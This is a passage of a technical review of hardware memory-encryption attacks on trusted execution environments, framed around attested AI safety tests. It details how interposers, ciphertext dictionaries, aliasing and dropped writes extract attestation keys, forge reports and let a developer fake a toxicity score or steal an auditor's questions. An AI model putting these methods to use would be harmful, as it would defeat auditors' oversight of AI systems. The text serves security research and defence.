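In an attested safety test, the published score could provide this knowledge. Suppose the testing program writes its verdict on each answer to the same address, as 0 for harmless and 1 for toxic. Over 500 prompts, an observer who sees every write finds only two ciphertexts. If the published toxicity rate is 2.4%, the ciphertext that appears 12 times must mean toxic. The observer can then tell which prompts produced toxic answers without decrypting anything.

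Intel acknowledged this weakness when it introduced the new design. Johnson and colleagues state that the encryption protects against a hardware attacker only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the data is changing. It therefore protects against a thief who pulls out a memory module and reads what is left on it, but not against someone who watches the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory, while a program runs. WireTap and TEE.fail later used this kind of access to steal attestation keys.

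### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory protection has three separate goals. Confidentiality means that an outsider cannot learn the data. Integrity means that the processor can detect whether someone has altered the data. Freshness means that the processor gets the latest value written, not an older one. A system can have integrity without freshness, because an old value restored with its old tag still passes the integrity check.

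AES-XTS alone provides neither integrity nor freshness. If an attacker alters a ciphertext, the processor decrypts it to 16 bytes of nonsense and continues running. If the attacker restores an old ciphertext, the processor decrypts it to the old value. In the safety test, an attacker could use this to reset the running count of toxic answers to zero.

Server chips make up for part of this by controlling which software may touch protected memory. Server SGX and TDX both store an ownership bit for each 64-byte line, in spare storage meant for error correction. The bit keeps host software from reading the ciphertext. If host software manages to write to an enclave's line, server SGX shuts down when the enclave next reads it. Software may also try to reach protected memory through a second address for the same location. The tree used to detect changes made this way, and Johnson and colleagues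 explain that the ownership bit now catches this attack.

Intel calls the ownership bit in TDX logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a 28-bit authentication tag, and according to *TME-Box* (2024) each tag covers one 64-byte line. A random guess has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the tag, and Wilke reports that a failed check permanently disables that memory location, so an attacker cannot keep guessing. But the tags are stored in the same memory modules as the data, and no integrity tree protects them. An attacker on the bus can therefore pass the check by restoring an old line together with its old tag. Cryptographic integrity also still uses AES-XTS encryption, so it does not hide repeated values.

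The table shows what protection each design offers against an attacker on the memory bus. The last column covers host software, which the access rules restrict.

| Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness | Host software's access to ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | Yes | Yes, 56-bit tags | Yes | None |
| Server SGX | Partial: repeated values show | No | No | None |
| TDX, logical integrity | Partial: repeated values show | No | No | Cannot read; TDX detects writes |
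| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Partial: repeated values show | Yes, 28-bit tags | No | Cannot read; TDX detects writes |
| SEV-SNP | Partial: repeated values show | No | No | Can read unless ciphertext hiding is on; cannot write |

A device on the bus bypasses the access rules. Two later attacks, Battering RAM and DDRop, used such devices to change what the processor reads.

Servers may be able to protect a large memory and still guarantee freshness. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) proposes a design that detects old data and reports that it runs about 10% slower than AES-XTS. The design would help only future chips. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in its current chips.

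### Membuster: secrets in the addresses

Even in client SGX, the processor encrypts the data it sends to memory but not the address, because an ordinary memory module needs an unencrypted address to find the right location. Gueron stated that hiding addresses was not a goal.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2020) showed how much the addresses can reveal. The attack, Membuster, uses a circuit board called an interposer, which sits between the processor and a memory module. The interposer copies the address signals to an analyser, which records them.

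One target was Hunspell, a widely used spell checker that keeps its dictionary in memory and reads a particular series of addresses to look up each word. The dictionary is public, so the attacker can run the same program beforehand and note which addresses belong to which word. They then match the addresses recorded during the attack against this list to recover the text of a secret document.

The processor's cache hides some lookups from an attacker watching the bus, because a word already in the cache produces no traffic there. Lee and colleagues therefore modified the software that assigns memory to enclaves so that it placed the dictionary on pages that compete for the same small part of the cache. The entries then kept pushing one another out, which the researchers call cache squeezing. Other programs on the machine could also fill that part of the cache. Neither method interrupts the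 enclave, so defences that look for frequent interruptions do not detect them.

From a list of 10,000 different words, the attack recovered 44% without these methods and 96% with cache squeezing. *The Wizard of Oz* was harder because its words repeat and tend to stay in the cache. Using both methods, the researchers recovered 85% of it, or 95% excluding very common words such as "the". They also recovered 82% of the words that a simulated email server looked up in the Memcached database. They ran each experiment on hardware only once because their access to the analyser was limited, but the results agreed with their simulations.

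A language model also looks up words. It starts by fetching a row of numbers for each word or word fragment in the prompt, and the row's address depends on the word. If the model runs on the CPU, someone watching the addresses might be able to work out an auditor's secret questions. Lee and colleagues did not try this. The known defence is to make a program's memory accesses independent of its data, which slows the program considerably. Encrypting the addresses would require new memory modules that can decrypt them.

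For several years, such attacks seemed unlikely because the equipment was expensive. Chuang and colleagues, citing the Membuster paper, note that earlier work put the cost of a setup at around $170,000. That was the purchase price of one analyser. Membuster also listed two that an attacker could rent, for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so a short attack was always much cheaper than $170,000.

### CipherLeaks and ciphertext hiding

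On AMD's servers, an attacker needed no equipment. SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's memory but originally let it read the ciphertext. In *CIPHERLEAKS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this access to steal private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. They succeeded even though OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning its timing and memory accesses did not depend on the key.

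Whenever a virtual machine hands control to the hypervisor, the processor saves the machine's registers in encrypted form, always at the same physical address. Wilke describes how the attack exploits this:

1. **Build a dictionary.** The virtual machine starts up with publicly known firmware. At certain points the attacker knows what a register must contain, for example because a loop is counting upwards. By noting the ciphertext each time, the attacker learned how every value from 0 to 128 looks in one particular register.
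2. **Interrupt the victim.** OpenSSL processes a private key in small chunks, and a function returns each chunk in that same register. The hypervisor withdraws access to a memory page so that the virtual machine stops just as the function returns.
3. **Look up the chunk.** The attacker reads the ciphertext of the saved register, finds it in the dictionary and moves on to the next chunk until the key is complete.

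AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released a fix for third-generation EPYC processors running SEV-SNP. The processor now combines the registers with a new random value before each encryption. Earlier generations got no such fix.

The fix protected only the saved registers. Li, Wilke and colleagues, in *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, showed that any page of memory can leak in the same way, sometimes without a dictionary. For example, constant-time code often swaps two numbers only if a secret bit is 1. To hide the choice, it writes both numbers back to memory in either case. But the ciphertext changes only if the numbers were swapped, so it reveals the bit.

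AMD advised programmers to work around the problem in software. They can store a counter next to each secret, combine the secret with a random number, or write each result to a new address. This is realistic for a small cryptographic library, though Wilke cites an automated tool for doing this that slowed such code by a factor of 2.4 to 17.5. Protecting all the memory a language model uses would be far harder.

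AI models are also vulnerable. Wilke describes research in which attackers watched the ciphertext during a single run of a neural network and rebuilt its weights well enough to reach 77% to 97% accuracy. In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) obtained information about the tokens, or word fragments, that a language model was processing. The host of an affected AMD server could therefore threaten the secrecy of both the developer's weights and the auditor's questions. *Heracles* (2025) added that the hypervisor can have the chip move encrypted pages to new addresses and re-encrypt them there, so tying encryption to the address no longer prevents comparisons between data from different places.

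AMD responded in hardware with ciphertext hiding, available on its Zen 5 EPYC processors. It stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, as Intel's server chips already did. But the encryption remains deterministic, and the ciphertext still travels over the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract OpenSSL signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server that supports the feature.

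## Reading keys from the memory bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks that read secret keys from the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap stole an attestation key from an Intel server with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail stole a provisioning certification key (PCK) from a newer server with DDR5 memory, which let the researchers forge SGX and TDX reports. Each attack used a passive interposer that cost less than $1,000 to build and copied the traffic without altering it.

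Neither attack broke the AES cipher. Both exploited the repeated ciphertexts that deterministic encryption produces.

### Building a dictionary of ciphertexts

As in CipherLeaks, the attacker compiles a dictionary of ciphertexts from moments when they already know what the program is writing.

The dictionary method works only on what Intel calls "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. A whole 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for any dictionary to cover. But cryptographic programs produce a lot of low-entropy data, because they process a long secret number a few bits at a time. A four-bit chunk has only 16 possible values, and a 256-bit number has 64 of these chunks. An attacker who can recognise 16 ciphertexts can therefore read the whole number, chunk by chunk.

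### How one signature can reveal the private key

Intel and AMD both sign attestation reports with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). ECDSA uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding an agreed point *G* to itself repeatedly gives 2*G*, 3*G* and so on, and the sequence repeats after *n* steps. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*. Calculating *Q* from *d* is quick, but the scheme is secure only if it is infeasible to calculate *d* from *Q*.

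To sign a message, the signer hashes it to get a number *h* and picks a random number *k*, which they must use only once. They then calculate the two halves of the signature:

*r* = the first coordinate of *kG*, mod *n*

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* mod *n*. Anyone who receives the message and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*. The second equation still has two unknowns, *k* and *d*, so it does not reveal the private key. But someone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation:

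*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*

For example, take the small curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, with all coordinates calculated mod 17, and let *G* = (5, 1), which gives *n* = 19. Suppose the private key is *d* = 6, the message's hash is *h* = 10 and the one-time number is *k* = 11.

- The point 11*G* is (13, 10), so *r* = 13.
- Since 7 × 11 = 77 = 4 × 19 + 1, the value of *k*⁻¹ is 7.
- Then *s* = 7 × (10 + 13 × 6) = 616, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 19.

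The signature is (13, 8).

The leak comes from calculating 11*G*. With 256-bit numbers, adding *G* to itself *k* times would take far too long, so programs first store a short table of multiples of *G*, then process *k* in chunks. With two-bit chunks, the table holds 0, *G*, 2*G* and 3*G*. In binary, 11 is 1011, which splits into the chunks 10 and 11. The program looks up chunk 10, which gives 2*G*, and multiplies it by four to get 8*G*. It then looks up chunk 11, which gives 3*G*, and adds it to get 11*G*.

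Suppose the program copies the entry it has looked up to the same place in memory each time. The attacker's dictionary for that place might look like this (the ciphertexts are invented):

| Chunk of *k* | Table entry | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 (nothing to add) | 5b1e… |
| 01 | *G* = (5, 1) | c273… |
| 10 | 2*G* = (6, 3) | 08fa… |
| 11 | 3*G* = (10, 6) | e94d… |

During the signing, the interposer records 08fa… and then e94d…. The attacker looks these up, finds the chunks 10 and 11, and concludes that *k* = 11. Since 13 × 3 = 39 = 2 × 19 + 1, the value of *r*⁻¹ is 3, and so

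*d* = (8 × 11 − 10) × 3 = 234, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 19.

The attacker now has the private key, and can confirm it by checking that 6*G* equals the public key, (16, 13).

Chuang and colleagues describe the same procedure for the keys that Intel's enclaves use. They build a dictionary of the table entries' ciphertexts and use it to identify each entry the program fetches.

The attacker can recover the private key without reading all of *k*. If two four-bit chunks are unreadable, only 256 candidates remain, and the attacker can test each one against the public key. An attacker who records many signatures needs far less information from each. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), which describes a different attack based on power consumption, notes that any reuse, bias or partial knowledge of the one-time numbers can be enough to recover the private key.

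### Why constant-time code does not help

Cryptographic programmers have long known that table lookups can leak secrets. If a program reads only the entry it needs, the address of that entry reveals the chunk of *k* used to look it up. Constant-time code instead reads every entry at each lookup and uses arithmetic to discard all but one, so the addresses and timing are the same for every *k*.

However, the program still has to store the selected entry somewhere. If it writes the entry to memory, the ciphertext depends on which entry it selected, and an attacker can use a dictionary to identify the chunk. Constant-time programming hides which addresses a program accesses and how long it takes, but it was never meant to hide the data itself, which programmers left to memory encryption.

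*Obelix* (2025) describes constant-time code as "particularly vulnerable" to attacks on ciphertext. One likely reason is that such code runs the same steps in the same order for every key, so an attacker who knows the code can tell which chunk of the key each write belongs to.

The problem extends beyond Intel's enclaves. *CipherGuard* (2025) describes an attack on ECDSA code in OpenSSL that processes *k* one bit at a time, so the attacker has only two values to tell apart. The paper also lists vulnerable signature code in the WolfSSL and MbedTLS libraries and in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers.

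One of the workarounds that AMD recommended hides the pattern with random numbers, called masks. Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues (2022), in *Cipherfix*, built a tool that adds masks to existing programs:

stored value = secret ⊕ mask

The program keeps the mask so that it can recover the secret later. Because the mask changes with every write, the same secret no longer produces the same ciphertext. But Wichelmann and colleagues calculate that a mask as short as 8 bits can be expected to repeat after about 16 writes, so one version of their tool applies longer masks that also cover neighbouring bytes.

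The tool must also find every place a secret goes, including inside the libraries that a program calls. Even secrets held only in the processor's registers can reach memory, because the operating system saves the registers there whenever it switches between programs. Wichelmann and colleagues assume that the operating system inside the virtual machine protects these saved values separately.

The masking tool is designed to protect against an attacker who can read all the encrypted memory but not change it. An attacker with a passive interposer can do no more than that, so masking should also work against this attack. It would have to cover Intel's signing enclaves and every secret in the customer's own programs.

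### WireTap: an attestation key in 45 minutes

*WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to SGX on Intel's server chips, targeting the quoting enclave's attestation key. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers slowed the memory bus enough to record its traffic with cheap second-hand equipment. They also took control of the enclave's execution and flushed its data from the cache, so that the data had to cross the bus. They extracted the key within 45 minutes.

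With this key they could sign quotes for any SGX enclave, as earlier researchers had done using keys extracted with Foreshadow and SGAxe. Those attacks exploited flaws in how the chip handled plaintext, which Intel could fix with microcode. WireTap exploited the design of the encryption engine, which microcode cannot change.

WireTap seemed at first to affect a limited range of systems. Intel describes it as specific to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, and those chips do not generally offer TDX. Confidential virtual machines run mostly on newer servers, many of which use DDR5 memory. DDR5 is faster, so its traffic is harder to record.

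### TEE.fail: the PCK from one signing operation

Chuang and colleagues extended the attack to DDR5 memory with TEE.fail, announced on 28 October 2025. They tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips as affected too.

Intel servers enable SGX or TDX only if they have at least eight memory modules. Each DDR5 module has two channels, so data can travel over any of 16 channels, and the researchers could record only one. They worked out how the processor assigns physical addresses to channels, then modified the host's operating system to place the memory they wanted to watch on the channel they were recording.

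Like WireTap, TEE.fail flushed the data from the cache to force it onto the bus. To match each recorded transfer to a step of the program, it also withdrew access to selected memory pages, which stops an enclave at predictable points, and synchronised the recording with these stops.

All of this used powers that TEE designers already assume a hostile host has. Encryption was supposed to make these powers harmless.

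The researchers targeted the provisioning certification enclave, which certifies a machine's attestation keys by signing them with the PCK, using ECDSA. On a fully updated server, they needed to observe only one signing operation to recover the PCK.

SGX and TDX use separate quoting enclaves with separate attestation keys, so stealing one attestation key does not automatically compromise both. The PCK certifies the keys for both, so a thief who has it can forge either kind of quote. The chain of signatures looks like this:

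Intel's root certificate → PCK certificate (genuine) → attestation key (made by the thief) → quote (written by the thief)

As a demonstration, the researchers forged a TDX report with impossible measurements, and Intel's verification library accepted it. The library checks the signatures, the certificates and the machine's security status, but the verifier must decide which measurements to accept. A careful verifier would therefore have rejected this report. But the test showed that the researchers could put any values in the measurement fields, and a real forger would use the values the verifier expects.

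The small curve makes it clear why the library had no way to object. Suppose the thief, who now knows that *d* = 6, wants to sign a false report whose hash is *h* = 15. They choose *k* = 2. Since 2*G* = (6, 3), *r* = 6, and since 2 × 10 = 20 = 19 + 1, *k*⁻¹ = 10. Then

*s* = 10 × (15 + 6 × 6) = 510, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 19.

To check a signature, the verifier calculates the point

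(*hs*⁻¹)*G* + (*rs*⁻¹)*Q*

and accepts if its first coordinate equals *r*. In this case *s*⁻¹ = 6, so the two multipliers are 15 × 6 = 90 and 6 × 6 = 36, or 14 and 17 after dividing by 19 and keeping the remainders. The verifier calculates 14*G* + 17*Q* and gets (6, 3), whose first coordinate is 6. The signature is valid. The calculation uses the message, the signature and the public key, and none of these depends on whether the signer was an enclave or a laptop.

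Chuang and colleagues then used forged reports against deployed services, including BuilderNet, which is part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, and applications that also relied on NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

### Taking an application's secrets directly

If the PCK were the only problem, Intel might contain the damage by protecting its own enclaves better, for example with masking. Chuang and colleagues tested whether this would be enough by attacking Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep the data in its programs private. Its currency was then worth $57 million in total.

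Secret Network relies on a single master key, and every validator (a computer that helps run the blockchain) keeps a copy in an enclave. Without attacking Intel's enclaves, the researchers read a private key from the Secret Network enclave on one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which breaks the confidentiality of the entire network. They could instead have used their stolen PCK to pose as a new validator.

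The key they read belonged to a different scheme, Elliptic Curve Diffie–Hellman (ECDH), which lets two parties agree on a shared secret. Each party multiplies the other's public point by their own private key:

*a*(*bG*) = *b*(*aG*)

In ECDSA, the program multiplies a point by the one-time number *k*, so an attacker who reads *k* must still use the signature equation to calculate the private key from it. The attacker doesn't need that step in ECDH, because the program multiplies by the private key itself.

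The network's confidentiality depended on the physical security of every validator, because compromising one machine was enough to expose the master key. An auditor who loads the same secret test questions into TEEs on many developers' servers would face a similar risk.

TEE.fail also extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it restricts only what software can read. AMD has confirmed that the attack compromises the confidentiality of encrypted data while a program is running.

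The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. The researchers extracted keys belonging to software inside the virtual machine, but they do not report extracting the VCEK, the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. They therefore did not show that an interposer lets someone forge those reports.

Even so, a stolen OpenSSL key could undermine a genuine report. If the program uses the key for its connections and the report includes the key's hash, an attacker can impersonate the attested program while presenting its real report. An auditor might then send secret questions to the attacker. If a testing program signs its scores with its own key, an attacker who steals that key could sign different scores.

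### What the attacker needs

A passive interposer attack needs physical access to the server and control of the host's software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) stresses that someone must install the device on the machine, so an attacker cannot carry out the whole attack over a network. The server's owner has both the physical access and the software control, and a technician with administrator rights might too, but another customer renting space on the same server has neither.

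Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on who the TEE is meant to keep out. Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors expect server TEEs to run in data centres where the operator provides physical security. Many blockchain projects instead use them to avoid trusting the operator, and let anyone join with their own machine if it passes attestation. A developer who runs an attested safety test on its own servers is in the same position as those operators. It can open the case and replace the operating system, and it may want a better score.

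*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier DDR5 interposers as bulky and notes that slowing the memory bus makes an attack easier to notice. This might protect a customer whose virtual machine is running on the server, if the customer or the data centre's staff are looking for signs of an attack.

It does little against someone who wants to forge reports. The forger can buy a suitable server, extract its PCK in private while no customer is using it, then remove the interposer and restore the server. The forger can then sign reports on another computer for as long as verifiers accept the key. Someone who wants the weights or the test questions from a genuine TEE must have the interposer in place while that TEE is using them, unless they can use a forged report to persuade the owner to send the data elsewhere.

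### What a verifier cannot see

A passive interposer changes nothing in memory, so checks for altered data can't detect it. This includes TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode, whose authentication tags would all match. The machine still produces genuine reports with the correct measurement and up-to-date firmware versions. Those reports describe the software and firmware that the machine loaded and contain no evidence of any device attached to the memory bus.

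Forged reports are just as hard to recognise. Sending a fresh random number or requiring the latest firmware does not help, because the forger can satisfy both demands. The verifier can still link a report to a particular machine through its PCK certificate. But if that machine's owner has the PCK, its genuine and forged reports both chain to the same valid certificate, and the verifier cannot tell them apart by their signatures alone.

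## Changing what the processor reads: BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop

WireTap and TEE.fail copied memory traffic without altering it. BadRAM (2024), Battering RAM (2025) and DDRop (2026) instead change what the processor reads from memory, using equipment that costs about $10, $50 and $159 respectively. BadRAM and Battering RAM made AMD servers sign attestation reports with false measurements, and DDRop did the same on Intel TDX. None of these attacks needed a stolen key, because genuine hardware signed the false reports.

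All three attacks exploit the lack of freshness checks in server memory encryption. An attacker who restores an old value in memory can undo whatever a program has written there since.

### Two addresses for one memory cell

Software alone cannot easily replay old data. SEV-SNP blocks the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's memory, and Intel's server designs detect such writes. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for protecting the connection between processor and memory, concluded that these barriers rule out replay by software, so an attacker would have to intercept traffic on the memory bus or install a malicious memory module. It also considered Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Known Rowhammer attacks flipped fewer than 10 bits in a line of memory, but a replay must reproduce the old data exactly.

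Memory aliasing bypasses the processor's access checks. The processor allows or blocks each access based on its physical address, assuming that each address leads to a different memory cell. Aliasing makes two addresses lead to the same cell. If one belongs to a confidential virtual machine and the other to the hypervisor, the processor lets the hypervisor reach the virtual machine's data through the hypervisor's own address.

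For example, take a tiny memory module with eight cells, numbered 000 to 111 in binary. If the processor has been misled into treating it as a 16-cell module, it uses addresses from 0000 to 1111. The module ignores the extra first digit, so 0101 and 1101 both reach cell 101. Suppose that 0101 belongs to the virtual machine running a safety test and 1101 belongs to the hypervisor (the ciphertexts are invented):

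| Step | Address used | Ciphertext in cell 101 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The testing program sets its count of toxic answers to 0 | 0101 | a7c4… |
| The hypervisor copies the ciphertext | 1101 | a7c4… |
| The testing program raises the count to 12 | 0101 | 19f2… |
| The hypervisor writes the old ciphertext back | 1101 | a7c4… |
| The testing program reads the count and gets 0 | 0101 | a7c4… |

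This is a replay attack. On a real server the attacker must also get the timing right, because the processor may still hold the newer value in its cache.

The attacker can replay old ciphertext only at its original physical address and under the same key, because the encryption depends on both. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine a new key at launch, so ciphertext from one virtual machine decrypts to random-looking noise in another. Invented ciphertext also decrypts to noise. Replay therefore limits the attacker to values already encrypted with the right key at the right address, but this was enough to forge a measurement.

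### BadRAM: a module that misreports its size

Every memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size, speed and other properties. When a server starts, its BIOS reads this chip and configures the processor's memory controller to match. Nothing authenticates the stored data, so a BadRAM attacker can edit it to make the module appear twice its real size, which creates the extra address digit in the example above.

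Wilke, who led the work jointly with Jesse De Meulemeester, estimates that the equipment costs about $10. The attacker needs to handle one memory module once, briefly, and can then do the rest remotely with administrator rights on the host. A dishonest data-centre employee could make the change, or someone who handles the modules before delivery. The server contains no added hardware for an inspector to find.

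Some attackers may not need physical access. Manufacturers normally lock the stored data, but the researchers found two DDR4 modules on sale without the lock, so software could potentially rewrite the data on them. Neither module fitted their test servers, though AMD's severity rating allows for an attacker with only software access. *A Script, a RAM Chip, and Windows 11's Toughest Defenses Fall* (2026) reports that researchers from two UK universities have since used a script to alter modules in ordinary desktops and laptops, and used the altered modules to defeat Windows 11's defences.

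AMD's central promise for SEV-SNP is that a virtual machine reading a private page "must always read the value it last wrote". The processor enforces this with a table of page owners, which the hypervisor is not allowed to edit directly. But the table is stored unencrypted in ordinary memory, so the hypervisor can edit it through an alias. On a third-generation EPYC server, the researchers swapped two of a virtual machine's pages without triggering an error. This brought back a group of older attacks that AMD had introduced the table to prevent. If the virtual machine runs a suitable service, an attacker can use them to decrypt its memory and run code inside it.

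### Replacing an AMD measurement

BadRAM also undermined attestation, because AMD's Secure Processor keeps each virtual machine's measurement in main memory. It encrypts these measurements with its own key, which it uses for every virtual machine and changes only when the server restarts. An encrypted measurement from one launch therefore still decrypts correctly during a later launch if it is at the same physical address, which the hypervisor chooses.

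The attack has three stages:

1. **Record the genuine measurement.** The attacker launches the customer's unmodified virtual machine, copies its encrypted measurement and shuts it down. The hypervisor can launch the same software as often as it likes without involving the customer.
2. **Launch a modified copy.** The attacker adds a back door to the software and launches it with the measurement stored at the same address as before. The Secure Processor correctly measures the modified software, and the result differs from the value the customer expects.
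3. **Restore the old measurement.** Just before the launch finishes, the attacker uses the alias to overwrite the new encrypted measurement with the recorded one. From then on, the Secure Processor puts the genuine software's measurement in every report it signs.

AMD also lets a customer state the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor then refuses to start a virtual machine that does not match. This check failed too, because the attacker restored the old measurement before the comparison.

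The researchers carried out the whole attack on a common setup for confidential virtual machines. In this setup, a small program starts first and sends the machine's owner an attestation report. If the report is correct, the owner sends back the key for the encrypted disk that holds the full operating system. The researchers' back door in the small program passed this key to the hypervisor, which could then read and change everything on the disk. The owner could not find the back door because the small program cannot be accessed once the full system is running.

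A developer could use the same method to fake an attested safety test. It would record the measurement of the auditor's published testing program, then launch a different program that outputs whatever score the developer chose. The attestation report would match the published code and carry a valid AMD signature.

### Intel's start-up checks

Intel's designs resisted BadRAM better. Client SGX detects altered and outdated data, so BadRAM could not change anything in an enclave, but it could reveal exactly which 64-byte lines the enclave had written. Every write produces new ciphertext, which an attacker can detect by comparing the ciphertext before and after. Membuster had obtained similar information with a far more expensive analyser, although it could also detect reads, which BadRAM misses because they leave the ciphertext unchanged.

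Intel had already added defences against aliases to server SGX and TDX. The ownership bit catches host software that uses an alias, but it doesn't help when both addresses lie inside protected memory, because accesses through either one look legitimate. Trusted Intel code therefore searches for such pairs when the server starts.

Wilke and colleagues tested both defences. On a server with SGX, they reserved a protected area small enough that all its aliases fell outside it. Enclaves ran normally, and reading their memory through an alias returned only zeros. When they enlarged the area until it contained its own aliases, the server failed to start. A TDX server with altered memory modules started, but it would not run any confidential virtual machines or enclaves.

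The researchers told AMD about BadRAM in February 2024 and published it that December. AMD issued a firmware update that checks the memory configuration at start-up, much as Intel's code does. Other processor designs may need a similar check. Wilke judges from Arm's design documents that its confidential computing architecture should include an alias check. In February 2026, Van Bulck and others used aliasing to bypass memory protection on RISC-V, an open processor design, and proposed a firmware fix.

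### Battering RAM: aliasing after the check

A check at start-up cannot rule out aliases that appear later. Battering RAM, which De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and two colleagues disclosed in autumn 2025, uses an interposer between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. While the server starts, the interposer passes every address along unchanged, so the check finds no aliases. The attacker then switches it on (The Hacker News, 2025), and it begins redirecting protected addresses to places the attacker controls. KU Leuven, the team's university, says the hardware costs less than 50 euros.

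This attack compromised server SGX more severely than BadRAM had, because server SGX encrypts all its protected memory with a single key. Decryption depends only on that key and the physical address, not on which enclave is reading. If two enclaves use the same physical address at different times, each can decrypt what the other stored there.

An attacker can therefore write their own enclave and use it to decrypt a victim's data. They capture the victim's ciphertext, assign the same physical address to their own enclave and replay the ciphertext there. The processor decrypts it, and the attacker's enclave outputs the plaintext. To change the victim's data, the attacker has their enclave encrypt data of their choice at that address, then replays the resulting ciphertext when the victim is using the address. The shared key lets the attacker write any value, whereas BadRAM could only restore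 values that the victim had already stored or turn them into noise.

SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that Battering RAM gives "arbitrary plaintext access to SGX-protected memory". Intel's signing enclaves keep their keys in that memory, so this access might also let an attacker steal an attestation key.

The shared-key method does not work between SEV-SNP virtual machines, because each has its own key. But the Secure Processor encrypts all their measurements with one key. An attacker who turns on aliasing after AMD's new check can therefore replay an old measurement, as in BadRAM. The researchers report that Battering RAM broke SEV-SNP attestation on fully patched systems.

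Neither vendor treated this as a flaw to fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no mitigation because its published threat model excludes the attack. Intel says Battering RAM and WireTap are both specific to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

Servers with DDR5 memory seemed safer because DDR5 sends commands and addresses over the same few wires. An interposer that tampers with an address is therefore likely to garble commands too. De Meulemeester and colleagues consider Battering RAM's form of aliasing impractical on DDR5.

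Attackers could still alter the commands themselves. *REFault* describes a low-cost interposer that changes DDR5 commands on their way to the module. Gloor, Jattke and Razavi built it to study Rowhammer, which required turning off the commands that regularly refresh the memory's contents. All three later worked on DDRop, which a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026.

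DDRop makes the memory module ignore a write. DDR5 modules check incoming commands for transmission errors. If a module finds an error, it discards the command and alerts the processor. DDRop introduces an error and suppresses the alert, so the processor continues as though the write had succeeded while the old value remains in memory. In the earlier example, the attacker would only have to drop the write that raised the count to 12, instead of copying and restoring the ciphertext for a count of 0.

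The parts for one DDRop device cost $159 when the team built ten, not counting labour and development. Unlike TEE.fail's equipment, it lets the memory bus run at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and then work entirely through software, using control of the BIOS and hypervisor. The team has published its designs and code, so others can repeat the work.

De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a technician with access to the racks, a supplier who plants the device before delivery, or an authority that compels access.

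The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. (*CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, 2024) had already reversed writes on SEV-SNP using software alone.)

### From a dropped write to any address on TDX

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls the page tables that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. TDX encrypts the tables for private memory with the virtual machine's own key and lets only the TDX module, a trusted piece of Intel software, edit them. The hypervisor still supplies the memory, so it can request that the module add a new page to the tables.

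The module first fills the new page with empty entries so that its old contents cannot take effect. DDRop drops these writes, so the old contents remain and the processor treats them as page-table entries.

The attacker can choose those contents in advance because they also run their own confidential virtual machine on the server. TDX encrypts this machine's page tables with the same key as its ordinary data. Data that the attacker prepared at the right address therefore decrypts to valid page-table entries, which can point to any physical address in the server. The attacker's virtual machine can then read and write at that address. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

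They used it against two kinds of target. The first was another customer's virtual machine. TDX keeps a control structure for each virtual machine, which records its settings and measurements. One setting, normally off, lets the hypervisor inspect the machine's memory for debugging. The attacker's virtual machine can write to the victim's control structure, but it encrypts what it writes with its own key. When the TDX module decrypts the result with the victim's key, it gets random bits. The debug setting is one of those bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand.

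Once debugging is on, the hypervisor can use Intel's debugging functions to copy the victim's memory in plaintext. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, which turns debugging off. A verifier who refuses machines in debug mode would find nothing wrong in a later report, even though the attacker might already have copied the model's weights and the auditor's questions.

The researchers also forged the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine. That machine's control structure uses the attacker's key, so the attacker can write meaningful values there instead of noise. The researchers launched a virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its launch measurement with the measurement of a legitimate virtual machine. When their machine requested an attestation report, the TDX module returned a valid report with the false measurement.

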